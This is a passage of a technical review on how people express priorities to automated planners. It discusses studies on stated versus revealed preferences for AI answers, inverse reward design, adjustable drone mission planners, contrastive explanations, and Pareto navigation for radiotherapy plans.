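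If a person's weights depend on the starting number, the ranges and the layout of the list, perhaps they had no weights before anyone asked. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites the psychologist Paul Slovic for the view that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. On this view, a better questionnaire can't uncover the true weights, because the questions help to create them.

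The psychologists Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron drew the opposite conclusion from the range experiments. As Monat recounts, weights did not change with the ranges in five of their six experiments, which they took as a sign that people carry a "true weight" from one situation to the next, possibly for moral reasons. The exception involved made-up scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants could not relate to anything they knew. People may well have settled priorities about familiar things but improvise when they have nothing familiar to go on.

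Still, a stable weight may not be the number that a weighted sum needs. A person may put safety first for years without having decided how many extra minutes a safer route is worth. Pöyhönen's results fit a middle position, in which people already have a rough order of priorities but make up the ratios between them when asked. If that is right, the order is more reliable than the numbers, and a system should show people the recommendations their numbers produce before acting on them.

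### What people say and what they reward

Chen and colleagues compared what people say they want from AI responses with what they reward. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated how much seven qualities mattered to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. Participants then held a median of six conversations each. Up to four language models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The researchers analyzed 29,347 answers from 21 models, comparing only answers to the same prompt.

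Length, which the survey didn't cover, had the strongest link to the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points and lists and headings added 1.9, while refusals and disclaimers subtracted 2.1.

Whether people who said a quality mattered more also rewarded it more depends on how the quality is measured. Chen and colleagues first used features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases as a stand-in for safety. On average, a standard deviation of extra priority raised the reward for the matching feature by only 0.09 points (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25). When they instead measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer, the figure rose to 0.93 points. That is still small, since the best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart.

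The first result is weak evidence that people don't know what they want, because most of the text features were poor measures of what people perceived. Cautionary phrases, for instance, had almost no relation to whether people found an answer safe. The second result also has a weakness, because models that people rated highly on one quality tended to do well on all of them. Removing this general quality reduced the effect to 0.29.

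Specific requests were more informative than people's relative priorities among the seven abstract qualities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones, but their relative priorities did not predict how much they rewarded length.

Personal information helped little in predicting which answer a person would prefer. A model without any ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding people's stated priorities, matched to text features, lowered that by 0.23 percentage points. Written feedback added 0.13 points, the largest gain from any personal information, while a better general model added 1.11. People differed consistently in how much they valued length, but six conversations were too few to estimate one person's taste. A developer who can offer only one slider would probably do better with "shorter or longer" than with "more informative".

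### An order or a clue

A system also has to interpret a setting, either as a literal order or as evidence of what the person wanted in the situations they had in mind.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so her weights contain no penalty for lava. When the robot later comes across lava, it may drive straight through if it takes the weights literally.

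Inverse reward design treats Alice's weights as a clue. The robot works out how those weights would make it behave on the maps that she had in mind. It then considers many candidates for what she really wants, and asks how good that behaviour would be by each candidate's standards:

probability of Alice's setting, given what she wants ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces on her maps)

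Here β measures how good Alice is at choosing settings, much as the slope did for the cyclist's choices. Her maps had no lava, so a candidate that penalizes lava explains her setting as well as one that ignores it, and both remain plausible. The robot then picks the path with the best worst-case result across the plausible candidates, which keeps it out of the lava.

In simulations where 5% of the map was lava, the cautious robot ran into it less often than a literal one, even when it had no category for lava and worked from raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when they first had to classify each patch as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot sometimes mistook lava for the target, and the cautious robot had more trouble inferring what its designer, Alice, might want because it had to start from terrain that was already classified. The experimenters picked the settings themselves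 or drew them at random, and no real designers took part.

The drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold. A cyclist who set the speed slider in July was not thinking about ice. In January, a planner that treats the slider as a clue to what the cyclist wants might avoid an icy road, but it might also avoid an excellent new bike path. It could also frustrate a cyclist who has studded tyres and wants the fast road anyway. A planner that follows the slider literally will send people over the ice, so it may produce worse outcomes, but it may also give people more control because they can predict what it will do and correct it.

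Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the solution to be asking the person when there is too little evidence. Another solution is to collect more evidence at the start. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers choose settings separately for several environments, and the system combines them as evidence of a single goal. The cyclist could set one balance for the commute and another for winter. But the available settings may not include what the person wants, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out. For example, a speed slider doesn't let someone show that they care about clean air.

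Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026), in *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, describe a program that directs search-and-rescue drones and treats the operator's settings as clues to what the operator values. The operator marks places on a map to visit or avoid, picks priorities such as trails, and builds instructions such as "Go north of the neighborhood". The program values each square of the map by a weighted sum of its features. It infers the weights from the marked places with a logistic model like the one for the cyclist, and allows for a 10% chance that the operator confused "visit" with "avoid" when marking a place. Picking a priority only raises the starting guess for that feature's average weight from 0 to 6, and the marked places can lower it again.

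That flexibility is useful for trails but risky for no-fly areas, which should be hard limits. The program also encodes a no-fly area as a weight, by giving high priority to an instruction to stay outside, so enough value inside the area could outweigh it. In the evaluation, a rival method that used the same features planned a flight through one operator's keep-out zone to follow a trail.

Ten public safety experts tried the program on a realistic search for a missing backpacker across 39 square kilometres of Colorado wilderness. The program needed 1.6% as much input as a rival method, which inferred the experts' priorities from flight paths they drew, and it took under 2 seconds instead of 14. Its average agreement with the experts was also higher on all five measures, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

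Neither of the two accuracy measures is strong evidence for the program. The first compared the program's weights with the features that experts listed in their own words, and both methods scored poorly, at 0.18 and 0.17 out of 1. The second measured error in rating 21 locations, where the program scored 0.025 and the other method scored 0.062. That measure divides each error by the method's own uncertainty, so a method can score better simply when its uncertainty is larger. The case for the program is therefore stronger on speed and effort than on accuracy.

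Several experts cared about peaks and ridges, but the program had no feature for them. One expert revised the inputs 17 times before being satisfied, and still thought about starting over.

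## Changing an automated planner's priorities during a mission

An operator's priorities can change during a mission, when the vehicles are already moving and the operator has only seconds to adjust the planner. A research group at MIT saw this problem in an experiment where one person supervised several unmanned vehicles with the help of a planner whose priorities were fixed. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that about 35% of the participants found the planner frustrating. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". The group's next experiment let people change the planner's priorities during the mission.

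### Four vehicles and three control panels

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which thirty people, most of them students, each supervised four simulated vehicles: two search drones, a search boat and an armed drone. Ten moving targets were hidden on the map, half of them hostile.

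The vehicles divided the work by auction. Each one bid on the tasks that would add most to its own plan's score, and the highest bidder got the task. The operator identified targets, created search tasks, accepted or changed the planner's proposed schedules, and approved every missile launch, but could not steer a vehicle directly.

Ten people used a planner with fixed priorities, which tried to assign as many tasks as possible, with extra credit for important ones, while limiting the time lost in switching between them. The other twenty could change what the planner aimed for by selecting from five quantities:

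- Area coverage: the vehicles explore as much new ground as possible, ignoring the operator's own search tasks and leaving known targets untracked.
- Search and loiter tasks: the vehicles go where the operator has told them to search or circle.
- Target tracking: the vehicles follow as many known targets as possible.
- Hostile destruction: the armed drone attacks hostile targets that another vehicle is tracking.
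- Fuel efficiency: the vehicles fly more slowly and refuel less often.

Ten of these people had radio buttons, which allow only one selection at a time. The other ten had checkboxes and could select any combination.

Selecting a quantity gave it a weight of 1.0, and deselecting it lowered the weight to 0.05. One unit of a selected quantity therefore counted as much as 20 units of an unselected one. Even when target tracking was deselected, a plan that tracked a target still scored slightly higher than an otherwise identical plan that did not.

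For missile strikes, that small reward would have been dangerous, because the planner could have added a strike whenever the armed drone had no higher-priority task. Clare and colleagues therefore gave hostile destruction a weight of 0 when it was deselected, so that the planner would not plan strikes without the operator's permission. A weight of 0 removes the reward for a strike but, unlike a hard limit, does not forbid one. As a second safeguard, the operator had to approve each launch.

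The researchers chose on-off controls over sliders because people who start from a given number tend to adjust it too little. But neither the checkbox panel nor the radio-button panel could rank priorities. At one point the orders were to put tracking targets closely first, saving fuel second, and destroying hostile targets third. Checkboxes would have made all three equally important, and radio buttons allowed only one of them. Four of the ten people with radio buttons complained in writing about being limited to one choice.

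### What the operators achieved

Each person completed two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders throughout were to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, the orders changed every five minutes and prohibited strikes for the first ten minutes. The table gives average results, with the constant-orders mission before the slash and the changing-orders mission after it.

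| | Fixed priorities | Radio buttons | Checkboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 72% / 90% | 87% / 91% | 84% / 89% |
| Area covered | 61% / 60% | 62% / 61% | 64% / 63% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 80% / 70% | 75% / 85% | 95% / 95% |
| Own performance, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.8 / 3.0 | 3.1 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.7 |
| Confidence, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 2.9 / 2.8 | 3.7 / 3.2 |

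The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the four measures of overall mission performance: area covered, targets found, time spent tracking targets, and hostile targets destroyed. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference. For example, the group with fixed priorities found noticeably fewer targets under constant orders.

Under changing orders, that gap disappeared and all three groups found about 90% of the targets. Clare suggests that the new orders may have helped by reminding people of their goals or making those goals more specific. The targets were also in different places in the two missions, so one mission may have been easier. But if the reminders did help, a clear instruction to the operator can provide some of the benefit of an adjustable planner.

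Radio buttons worked best when there was one goal. For the first five minutes of the changing mission, the orders were to cover as much ground as possible to find new targets. People with radio buttons found 7.0 of the ten targets in that time, compared with 5.9 for checkboxes and 5.8 for fixed priorities.

When several goals mattered at once, people with radio buttons had to keep switching. They changed the priorities an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 times for people with checkboxes. Three of them also broke the rules of engagement by destroying a hostile target while strikes were prohibited, which no one else did. The armed drone attacked only if the operator had selected hostile destruction and then approved the launch. These safeguards failed because the same person controlled both.

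Clare suggests that these three may have focused too narrowly on one goal, or that making so many changes gave them more opportunities for error. The errors may also have clustered by chance. If three errors were spread at random among 30 people, all three would fall in the same group of ten about 9% of the time.

Checkboxes had the clearest advantage in situational awareness, meaning how well people kept track of what was going on. The researchers measured this by sending people questions during the mission and checking whether they relabelled unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. Under changing orders, people with checkboxes relabelled 90% of these targets correctly, compared with 77% for radio buttons and 47% for fixed priorities. Having to choose goals may have kept people more involved in the mission.

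These findings are less certain than they look, because Clare ran about 36 statistical tests and would expect about two false positives. After correcting for the number of tests, Clare counts the control panels as significantly different only in the self-ratings and the number of priority changes. Even the self-rating result is somewhat uncertain, since the test treated each person's two missions as if they came from two different people.

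A design fault also held back the group with fixed priorities. They could not stop the planner from proposing strikes during the ten minutes when strikes were prohibited. To refuse one, they had to click a button that also relabelled the hostile target as unknown. All ten did this at least once, and many never changed the label back. Clare left their strike totals for that mission out of the comparison. The extra work may also explain why they took 22 seconds to answer a question four minutes into the mission, while the other two groups took 9. The fault cannot explain all of their trouble with labels, because they also relabelled the fewest targets correctly under constant orders, when strikes were allowed.

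### Operators who still fought the planner

People with checkboxes were more confident and thought they had performed better, but they were not significantly more satisfied with the planner's plans. One wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things". Across all three groups, 53% of participants wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves. Some of the planner's odd choices may have had good reasons the screen did not show, such as a vehicle that would soon need fuel.

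Three of the twenty people who could adjust the planner's priorities noticed that it seemed to favour some selected quantities over others, although the weights were equal. Clare suspects a weakness in the planner or its design. Differences in the scales of the scores could also be the cause, as when scoring safety out of 10 changed the cyclist's route.

Clare and colleagues leave open whether the operators added judgement that no automatic planner could supply, or just set better weights than the designers had. The experiment could not separate these explanations because, unlike the fixed planner, the adjustable planners let people change the priorities and scored plans on different quantities, which the researchers had chosen to match the measures of success. A fairer comparison would include a planner that used the same five quantities and switched between them automatically whenever new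 orders arrived. If that planner did as well as the operators using checkboxes, the benefit would come from better weights, and a developer could provide it without a control panel.

An automatic switch would work only for changes that the developer had foreseen. The orders in this experiment came from a short script, and each closely matched one or more of the five quantities. Operators are more likely to improve on an automatic switch when an order is vague or the situation is new, but the experiment did not test that.

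### When more control gives worse scores

In an earlier experiment described by Clare, Forest and colleagues had six people plan drone missions in advance. Some versions of the program had sliders for the weights on five factors: target value, risk, the share of available missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged people to maximize target value and minimize time. A version without adjustable weights produced the best plans on those two measures, but people gave their highest ratings to the version that gave them the most control, and they trusted its plans more.

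One explanation is that people planned worse when they had more settings to handle, and another is that they cared about things the two measures left out. Forest and colleagues favoured the second, and participants said in discussions afterwards that they had decided for themselves how much risk to accept. But someone who had just planned badly might also mention risk to justify the result.

Comparing the plans on all five factors would help settle this. If a slower plan was also less risky, the person may have made a reasonable trade-off. If the plan was not Pareto-optimal, the person planned badly, at least on those factors.

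Even a reasonable trade can be a problem when the operator works for someone else. A commander who asked for speed and target value might not want each operator to choose a different level of risk. Or the commander might have left risk out by mistake and be glad that someone thought of it. The scores look the same whether the sliders are weakening the commander's control or correcting an incomplete order.

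In a third study, Bruni and Cummings had people match Tomahawk missiles to missions, either largely by hand or with a search program whose criteria they could choose and rank. Clare reports that the results were equally good either way, but people needed far fewer steps with the program.

People may value control even when they have very little of it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. Participants chose the algorithm more often when they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. The amount of change allowed made little difference to their choice.

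In those forecasting tasks, a little control improved the outcome because it stopped people from rejecting a good algorithm. The MIT operators could not switch their planner off, so their experiment could not have shown this benefit. The forecasting study also does not show whether people would choose good weights, because its participants changed individual forecasts.

### Showing what an edit would change

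An operator who cannot tell what a new weight will do has to learn by trial and error, as the people who used radio buttons seem to have done. A planner can help by comparing its plan with one it rejected. Researchers call this a contrastive explanation, because it explains why the planner chose one plan over the other.

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a program that explains the tradeoffs in a robot's plan for delivering packages inside a building. The robot has to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. For each criterion, the program looks for a plan that does noticeably better on it and as well as possible on the others. It then tells the user what the alternative would gain and lose. For example, another route might save five minutes but raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4.

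The program finds these alternatives by setting a limit on one criterion, so they can include plans that, like the cyclist's route B, would not rank first under any set of weights.

In an online experiment with 99 participants, Sukkerd and colleagues gave each person a set of priorities in dollars, such as $1 for every second of travel. The participants then judged whether the robot's plan was the best one available for those priorities. Everyone saw the plan and its expected results, and about half also saw the contrastive explanations. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% interval 2.0 to 7.1). The regression results imply the following rates for a typical participant and question:

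| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's plan fits the priorities | 68% correct | 89% correct |
| Robot's plan does not fit | 44% correct | 75% correct |

Without explanations, people did slightly worse than chance when the robot had the wrong priorities, yet they were about as confident as when its priorities were right. An operator in that position would see no reason to change the priorities. The experiment made the task easier than usual, though, because participants did not have to work out what they wanted.

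In *What Impact do my Preferences Have?* (2024), Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson describe OBJUST, a tool for robot missions that combines explanations with sliders. The user compares criteria two at a time, and the tool converts the answers into weights. It then shows the recommended route on a map next to the best route for each criterion alone, with a table of costs and a short written explanation.

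Their smallest example has only two routes worth considering, and lower numbers are better:

| Route | Travel time | Collisions | Privacy intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 3.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Safer | 4.0 | 1 | 2 |

OBJUST divides each cost by the lowest cost available for that criterion, then adds up the weighted results. With equal weights, the faster route wins because its total is lower, 1.33 against 1.39. Raising the weight on safety from 33% to 37%, with the rest split evenly, is enough to make the safer route win, which few people would guess from looking at the map.

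The division also affects what the weights mean. The safest route here has only one collision, so one extra collision doubles the safety penalty. If the safest route had ten, an extra collision would add only 10%, and the same slider position would protect the robot much less.

Wohlrab and colleagues first asked seven people to work out such routes with pen and paper. None could satisfactorily explain the result unless only one criterion counted. Seven people, including four of the original group, later tried OBJUST. Their explanations improved with each task, and all of them named the cost table as a favourite feature. The pilot study had no comparison group, so it shows that people found the tool helpful but not that they chose better weights with it.

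### Proposing a different plan

Suggesting a different plan is sometimes easier than saying which criterion should count for more. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a planning program that accepts such suggestions and uses them to infer what the person wants. In the paper's main example, a fire chief is planning the response to a small fire in Tempe, Arizona. The chief wants to send both small and big engines, post on social media and speak to the press, but the program's plan includes only some of these actions.

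The program looks for the smallest set of facts that would show the chief why the suggested plan cannot work. Here one fact is enough: in the program's model of the task, posting on social media rules out a separate press address. A second conflict remains, because the chief cannot send both kinds of engine. The program can then revise its plan in three ways:

- It can keep as many of the chief's actions as possible by adding a large penalty for each one it drops.
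- It can show the chief each pair of conflicting actions and ask which one to give up.
- It can list the largest combinations of the chief's actions that would work together and let the chief choose.

The first method takes the least effort, but it treats all the actions as equally important. In the example, it keeps the press address and the small engines, though the chief might have cared more about social media and the big engines. The other two methods let the chief state these preferences directly, but the number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of actions. With four actions, each method took about 30 seconds on the researchers' computer, which is acceptable for a fire chief planning ahead but too slow for operators who have only seconds to decide.

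Valmeekam and colleagues tested the explanations with 35 students on a simpler delivery problem. The program recommended a plan that looked wrong to the students because it relied on facts they did not have. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 wanted to know why the program had not chosen their plan, and 20 why it had chosen its plan over all others.

Of the students who asked about their own plan and then received a further explanation, 83% accepted the recommendation, compared with 42% of those who received all the missing facts at once. Information may be easier to absorb in smaller pieces, but the students chose their own question, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The study did not test whether the three ways of revising a plan bring it closer to what people want.

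### Turning a written strategy into constraints

Language models let an operator state priorities in ordinary words, as MeetMate does for meetings. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the board game Risk, in which players place troops on a map and fight for territory. The player types a strategy, and a language model breaks it into pairs. Each pair has an aim, such as reinforcing a border, and a constraint that the program can check, such as placing five troops on a particular territory. A search program then discards moves that violate the constraint before exploring them further. The player can accept the resulting plan or ask for changes.

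The researchers used 1,053 examples to compare the program's troop placements with those of people who had written down their strategies. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the average distance between the program's placements and the human ones was 0.51, where lower is better. The distance was 0.60 when the model simply answered a prompt and 0.76 when the search ran without the constraints. With the newer GPT-5.2, the program's advantage over a simple prompt was smaller (0.54 against 0.58).

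Eighteen people also played the game with three versions of the planner. One followed the player's strategy, one ignored it and optimized only for winning, and one was designed to work against it. On 7-point scales, people rated the version that followed their strategy significantly higher for alignment with their intentions, transparency, usability and trust. They did not rate the version that optimized only for winning significantly higher than the one that worked against their strategy.

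This suggests that people notice and dislike it when a planner ignores their strategy, even if the planner is trying to help them win. The study does not show that the constraints themselves made the difference, because it did not include another planner that tried to follow the player's strategy without constraints. It also relied entirely on ratings, so it does not show whether following the player's strategy led to better play.

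A misread strategy can do more harm as a strict constraint than as a weight, because the search skips every move the constraint rules out. One player, who described the yellow continent as a "get away" from which to reach any other, spread 14 troops over five territories on four continents. The program put all 14 on a single yellow territory. A player who sees the constraint can spot that mistake before accepting the plan, but if the strategy is vague, the player may not notice what it left out until later in the game.

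## Choosing from a set of precomputed trade-offs

The operators in the last section changed a priority and then saw the new plan. A system can also compute many Pareto-optimal plans in advance and let a person move among them with sliders, seeing immediately what each improvement makes worse. Specialists call this Pareto navigation, and some hospitals use it to plan radiotherapy.

Radiation that kills a tumor also harms the healthy tissue around it. Treatment for throat cancer, for example, may leave patients with a dry mouth or trouble swallowing. *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (Craft, 2013) describes the usual way of handling this conflict. A physician lists the desired doses, a planner adjusts the weights and limits, and the two go back and forth until the plan is satisfactory or time runs out. With Pareto navigation, either the physician or the planner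 can be the operator, while the patient receives the result.

### From a list of organs to a set of plans

The planner first decides which doses to treat as criteria and which as hard limits. Craft reserves hard limits for non-negotiable demands, but warns that if the limits are too loose, the set of plans becomes too large to cover well. Even so, when no plan was feasible in a stomach cancer study, *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, the planners relaxed the organ limits that were hardest to meet.

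The program then computes the plans. *Deliverable navigation for multicriteria step and shoot IMRT treatment planning* (Craft and Richter, 2012) describes a brain tumor case with 11 criteria. Eight were average doses to parts such as the eyes and optic nerves, and the other three concerned the dose in and just around the target. The program optimized each criterion alone, then all of them with equal weight, then pairs that conflicted strongly, for a total of 22 plans.

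When the user moves a slider, the program blends these stored plans. Suppose plan A gives a salivary gland an average of 20 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) and the larynx 50 Gy, while plan B gives the gland 30 Gy and the larynx 40 Gy. If the user asks for 23 Gy to the gland, the program mixes 70% of A with 30% of B, and the larynx slider moves to 47 Gy. With more plans and criteria, the program solves a small optimization problem to find the mix, fast enough for the display to update as the slider moves.

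The user can also lock a value that is good enough. Locking the gland's dose at 23 Gy or less removes every blend that exceeds that limit, so the other sliders have less room to move. *A Ray Tracing Technique for the Navigation on a Non-convex Pareto Front* (2020) traces the two controls, for selecting and restricting a value, to radiotherapy software developed by the German research institute Fraunhofer ITWM.

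A lock can also serve as evidence of what the user wants. *ALMo* (2026), a planning system for cervical cancer, treats a tightened limit on bladder dose as a sign that the physician cares more about the bladder, and changes which plans it displays. It treats an unchanged limit as confirmation, which is risky because a physician who never looked at the limit would also leave it unchanged.

### Why two plans can be blended

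Two radiation plans can be blended, unlike two cycling routes, because the dose in each small cube of tissue is the sum of every thin beam's intensity times its effect on that cube. Mixing 70% of plan A's beam intensities with 30% of plan B's therefore gives each cube exactly 70% of the dose it would get from plan A plus 30% of the dose it would get from plan B.

It follows that if both plans keep every cube of the spinal cord below 45 Gy, so does any blend. Average doses blend in exact proportion, as in the gland example. For other criteria f that the planner wants to minimize, blending is safe when f is convex, which means that for any share λ between 0 and 1:

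f(λ·dose A + (1 − λ)·dose B) ≤ λ·f(dose A) + (1 − λ)·f(dose B)

A blend of plans A and B scores at least as well as the same weighted average of their scores. For example, if the highest doses to an organ in A and B fall in different places, the blend's highest dose is lower than the weighted average of the two. Convexity also means that the frontier has no dents, so optimizing weighted sums of the objectives can find all of it. A blend may still be slightly worse than the best possible plan nearby, but storing more plans narrows that gap.

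Some common limits are not convex. Suppose less than 10% of the stomach may receive 40 Gy or more. Plan A gives 60 Gy to 8% of the stomach at one end and 20 Gy to the rest, while plan B does the same at the other end. Both plans meet the limit, but an equal blend breaks it by giving 40 Gy to both ends, or 16% of the stomach. Craft expects this to be rare, since workable plans tend to confine the high dose to the part of the stomach closest to the tumor.

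### When the deliverable plan falls short

The equipment can also make blended plans hard to deliver. A blend of two plans with five beams each may need ten beams. Many machines shape each beam with sliding metal leaves and deliver the dose through a sequence of openings. In the brain tumor case, each stored plan had 50 openings, so a blend of 11 plans could need 550, which would take far too long to deliver.

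Many systems therefore blend idealized plans that ignore the leaves, then convert the chosen blend into a deliverable plan. The conversion only approximates the ideal beam pattern, and the program then recalculates the dose by a different method. Craft and Richter suggest storing deliverable plans from the start and blending only a few at a time. In one test, cutting a blend from five plans to three changed the criteria by an average of only 0.8% of their range.

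The gap between the displayed and the deliverable dose matters most in arc therapy, where the machine delivers radiation while rotating around the patient. *Volumetric‐modulated arc therapy using multicriteria optimization for body and extremity sarcoma* reports that the gap was often unacceptably large in early experience with one commercial system. It has since shrunk, at least in some systems. Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025), in *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, found differences of at most 0.7 Gy in average doses and 1.8 Gy in maximum doses among ten patients. But the 1.8 Gy difference was in the area around one patient's spinal cord and put the dose there over the limit, so the planner had to start again.

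Howard and colleagues also computed the set of plans ten times for one patient, with identical settings. In seven runs the sliders could reach the dose goal for a group of swallowing muscles, and in three they could not. The researchers suspect that randomness in the optimizer caused the difference. A planner who saw only one of those three runs would have wrongly concluded that the goal was impossible and settled for a plan that missed it.

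*Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* (2026) proposes letting the user navigate a convex approximation of a non-convex problem while the program converts each position into a feasible plan in real time. In *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans*, da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues (2026) computed 441 plans for a machine that treats brain tumors, one for every combination of two sliders with 21 positions each. This took 3 to 110 seconds per case, fast enough for clinics that scan and treat a patient on the same day. The problem stays convex because the program sets the beams' meeting points in advance.

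*Demo* (2025) has a neural network predict the dose as the user moves the sliders, instead of running the optimization. The network predicts only the dose, so another program still has to find a plan that delivers it.

### Who should move the sliders?

Craft argues that the physician should navigate, because the physician is most qualified to judge the trade-off. In the usual American workflow at the time, physicians only approved the finished plan.

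*Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) tested this using the cases of 22 past patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, 12 with brain tumors and 10 with prostate cancer. Physicians who had treated these patients navigated to new plans without seeing the old ones, which dosimetrists (specialist planners) had made. Two weeks later, the physicians compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which. A second physician, who had done none of the planning, also judged the prostate plans.

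| | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, planning physician | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prostate, planning physician | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Prostate, second physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The planning physicians chose their own plan for 5 of the 22 patients and the dosimetrist's for 12, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians' prostate plans gave less high-dose radiation to the rectum and bladder but covered the target less fully. Their brain plans gave more radiation to the brainstem.

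Navigation took the physicians an average of 10 minutes for prostate cases and 16 for brain cases. Müller and colleagues estimate that it saves them about 30% of their time on brain cases and none on prostate cases. But they compared times from the second half of the study, when the physicians had more practice, with staff members' estimates of how long the usual workflow takes.

In an earlier study, *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners* (Kierkels, Visser and colleagues, 2015), three novices used the sliders to plan treatments for 20 head and neck patients. Two oncologists blindly rated these plans and the ones experienced planners had made by the conventional method. On a 5-point scale for overall quality, the novices' plans averaged 3.6 and the experienced planners' averaged 3.8. The difference was not significant. When the oncologists saw both plans side by side,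 they preferred the conventional one in 60% of cases.

The novices took an average of 43 minutes per plan, compared with an estimated 205 with the conventional method. They also cut the average dose to the salivary gland on the side away from the tumor from 28.1 to 23.0 Gy. According to a statistical model, this would lower the risk of dry mouth from 27% to 19%. For some patients, however, the reduction came from giving too little radiation to the part of the target near the gland. The oncologists rejected some plans for that reason, so Kierkels and colleagues warn that the predicted benefit may be overstated.

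The swallowing structures had no sliders in that study, and the dose to some of them rose slightly. Howard and colleagues added sliders for the swallowing muscles and replanned treatment for ten throat cancer patients. They started from each patient's clinical plan, which the hospital had made with software trained on past cases. Their planner locked the limits for the spinal cord and brainstem and the coverage of the two higher-dose targets, then lowered the dose to the muscles before turning to the salivary glands and other organs.

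On average, the dose to the upper and middle swallowing muscles fell by 2.0 Gy and the dose to the lower ones by 3.4 Gy. In return, the high dose fitted less tightly around the targets, and three of the ten plans narrowly missed the coverage goal for the low-dose target, although all the clinical plans had met it. Navigation took 27 minutes on average, or 40 including the time to compute the plans. The team considers this too long for every patient.

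Navigation may account for only part of these gains, because the study included only patients whose clinical plans had missed a dose goal for the muscles, and a second attempt by almost any method would probably have improved some of those plans. The benefit to patients is also uncertain. An earlier clinical trial that improved swallowing cut the dose much more, by a median of 7.5 Gy for the upper and middle muscles and 21.4 Gy for the lower ones. No oncologist reviewed the new plans.

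### One patient or a whole hospital

A hospital can also use the sliders once, to set a protocol, and let a program apply it to every later patient. Craft reports that some groups prefer fixed procedures because they make quality more consistent. One such procedure handles criteria in strict order but gives up a little on one criterion to improve the next. For example, if the best achievable chance of controlling the tumor is 98%, the program requires at least 97% and reduces the dose to the lungs as far as that limit allows. Supporters of navigation reply that every patient has a different anatomy and medical history.

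Wheeler, West and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution*, combined navigation with a fixed protocol for prostate cancer at two hospitals. They used sliders to find a balance that suited each hospital, working through 10 of its past cases in discussion with its staff. The program stored the weights for the chosen balance and used them to make one plan for each of 20 other patients per hospital, with no further navigation.

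At each hospital, an oncologist and a dosimetrist did a blind comparison of these plans with the ones the patients had received. The oncologists preferred the automated plan for 31 of the 40 patients and the original for 3, and rated the other 6 pairs equal. The average dose to the rectum fell by 3.7 Gy at one hospital and 1.8 Gy at the other. Coverage of the target generally improved, but the high-dose region fitted less tightly around it.

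Wheeler and colleagues also checked whether a change made on one patient carries over to others. Switching between two slider settings changed the average rectum dose by 7.4 Gy for the patient they had used to choose the settings, and by an average of 8.7 Gy for nine others. The protocol was therefore easy to steer. But the same balance may not be right for every patient, so Wheeler and colleagues recommend comparing their protocol with navigation for each patient.

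*Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* (2026) describes a more automated approach, in which a program generates the set of plans and carries out the rest of the process for prostate and pelvic treatments. Its plans were comparable to manual ones overall and better on most measures of organ dose, though the sample was small. A dosimetrist needed to make only minor changes to most of the plans before use.

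### Better aligned or better optimized?

A physician may prefer a new plan because its trade-offs are closer to what the physician wants, or because it is better optimized and gives less dose to one organ without giving more to any other. Most of these studies cannot separate the two explanations, because the new plans also came from different software or an extra round of optimization. Wheeler and colleagues attribute their results to both.

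There is some evidence of better alignment at the first of the two hospitals. Its manual plans had kept the high dose tightly around the target but exposed the rectum to more radiation. In the blind comparison, its reviewers preferred the automated plans, which spared the rectum more, for 18 of 20 patients. After seeing the results, the hospital changed its manual planning to spare the rectum more too.

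The study by Müller and colleagues comes closest to isolating alignment. Both sets of plans came from navigation systems and used the same beam angles, so the main difference was who moved the sliders, though the templates and software versions also differed somewhat. The physicians did not tend to prefer their own plans, as they should have if navigation had let them express what they wanted.

Müller and colleagues suggest that experienced dosimetrists already know what their physicians like. The physicians also had little practice with the sliders. A single slider per organ can lower the dose to the bladder as a whole but cannot remove a hot spot from one corner of it.

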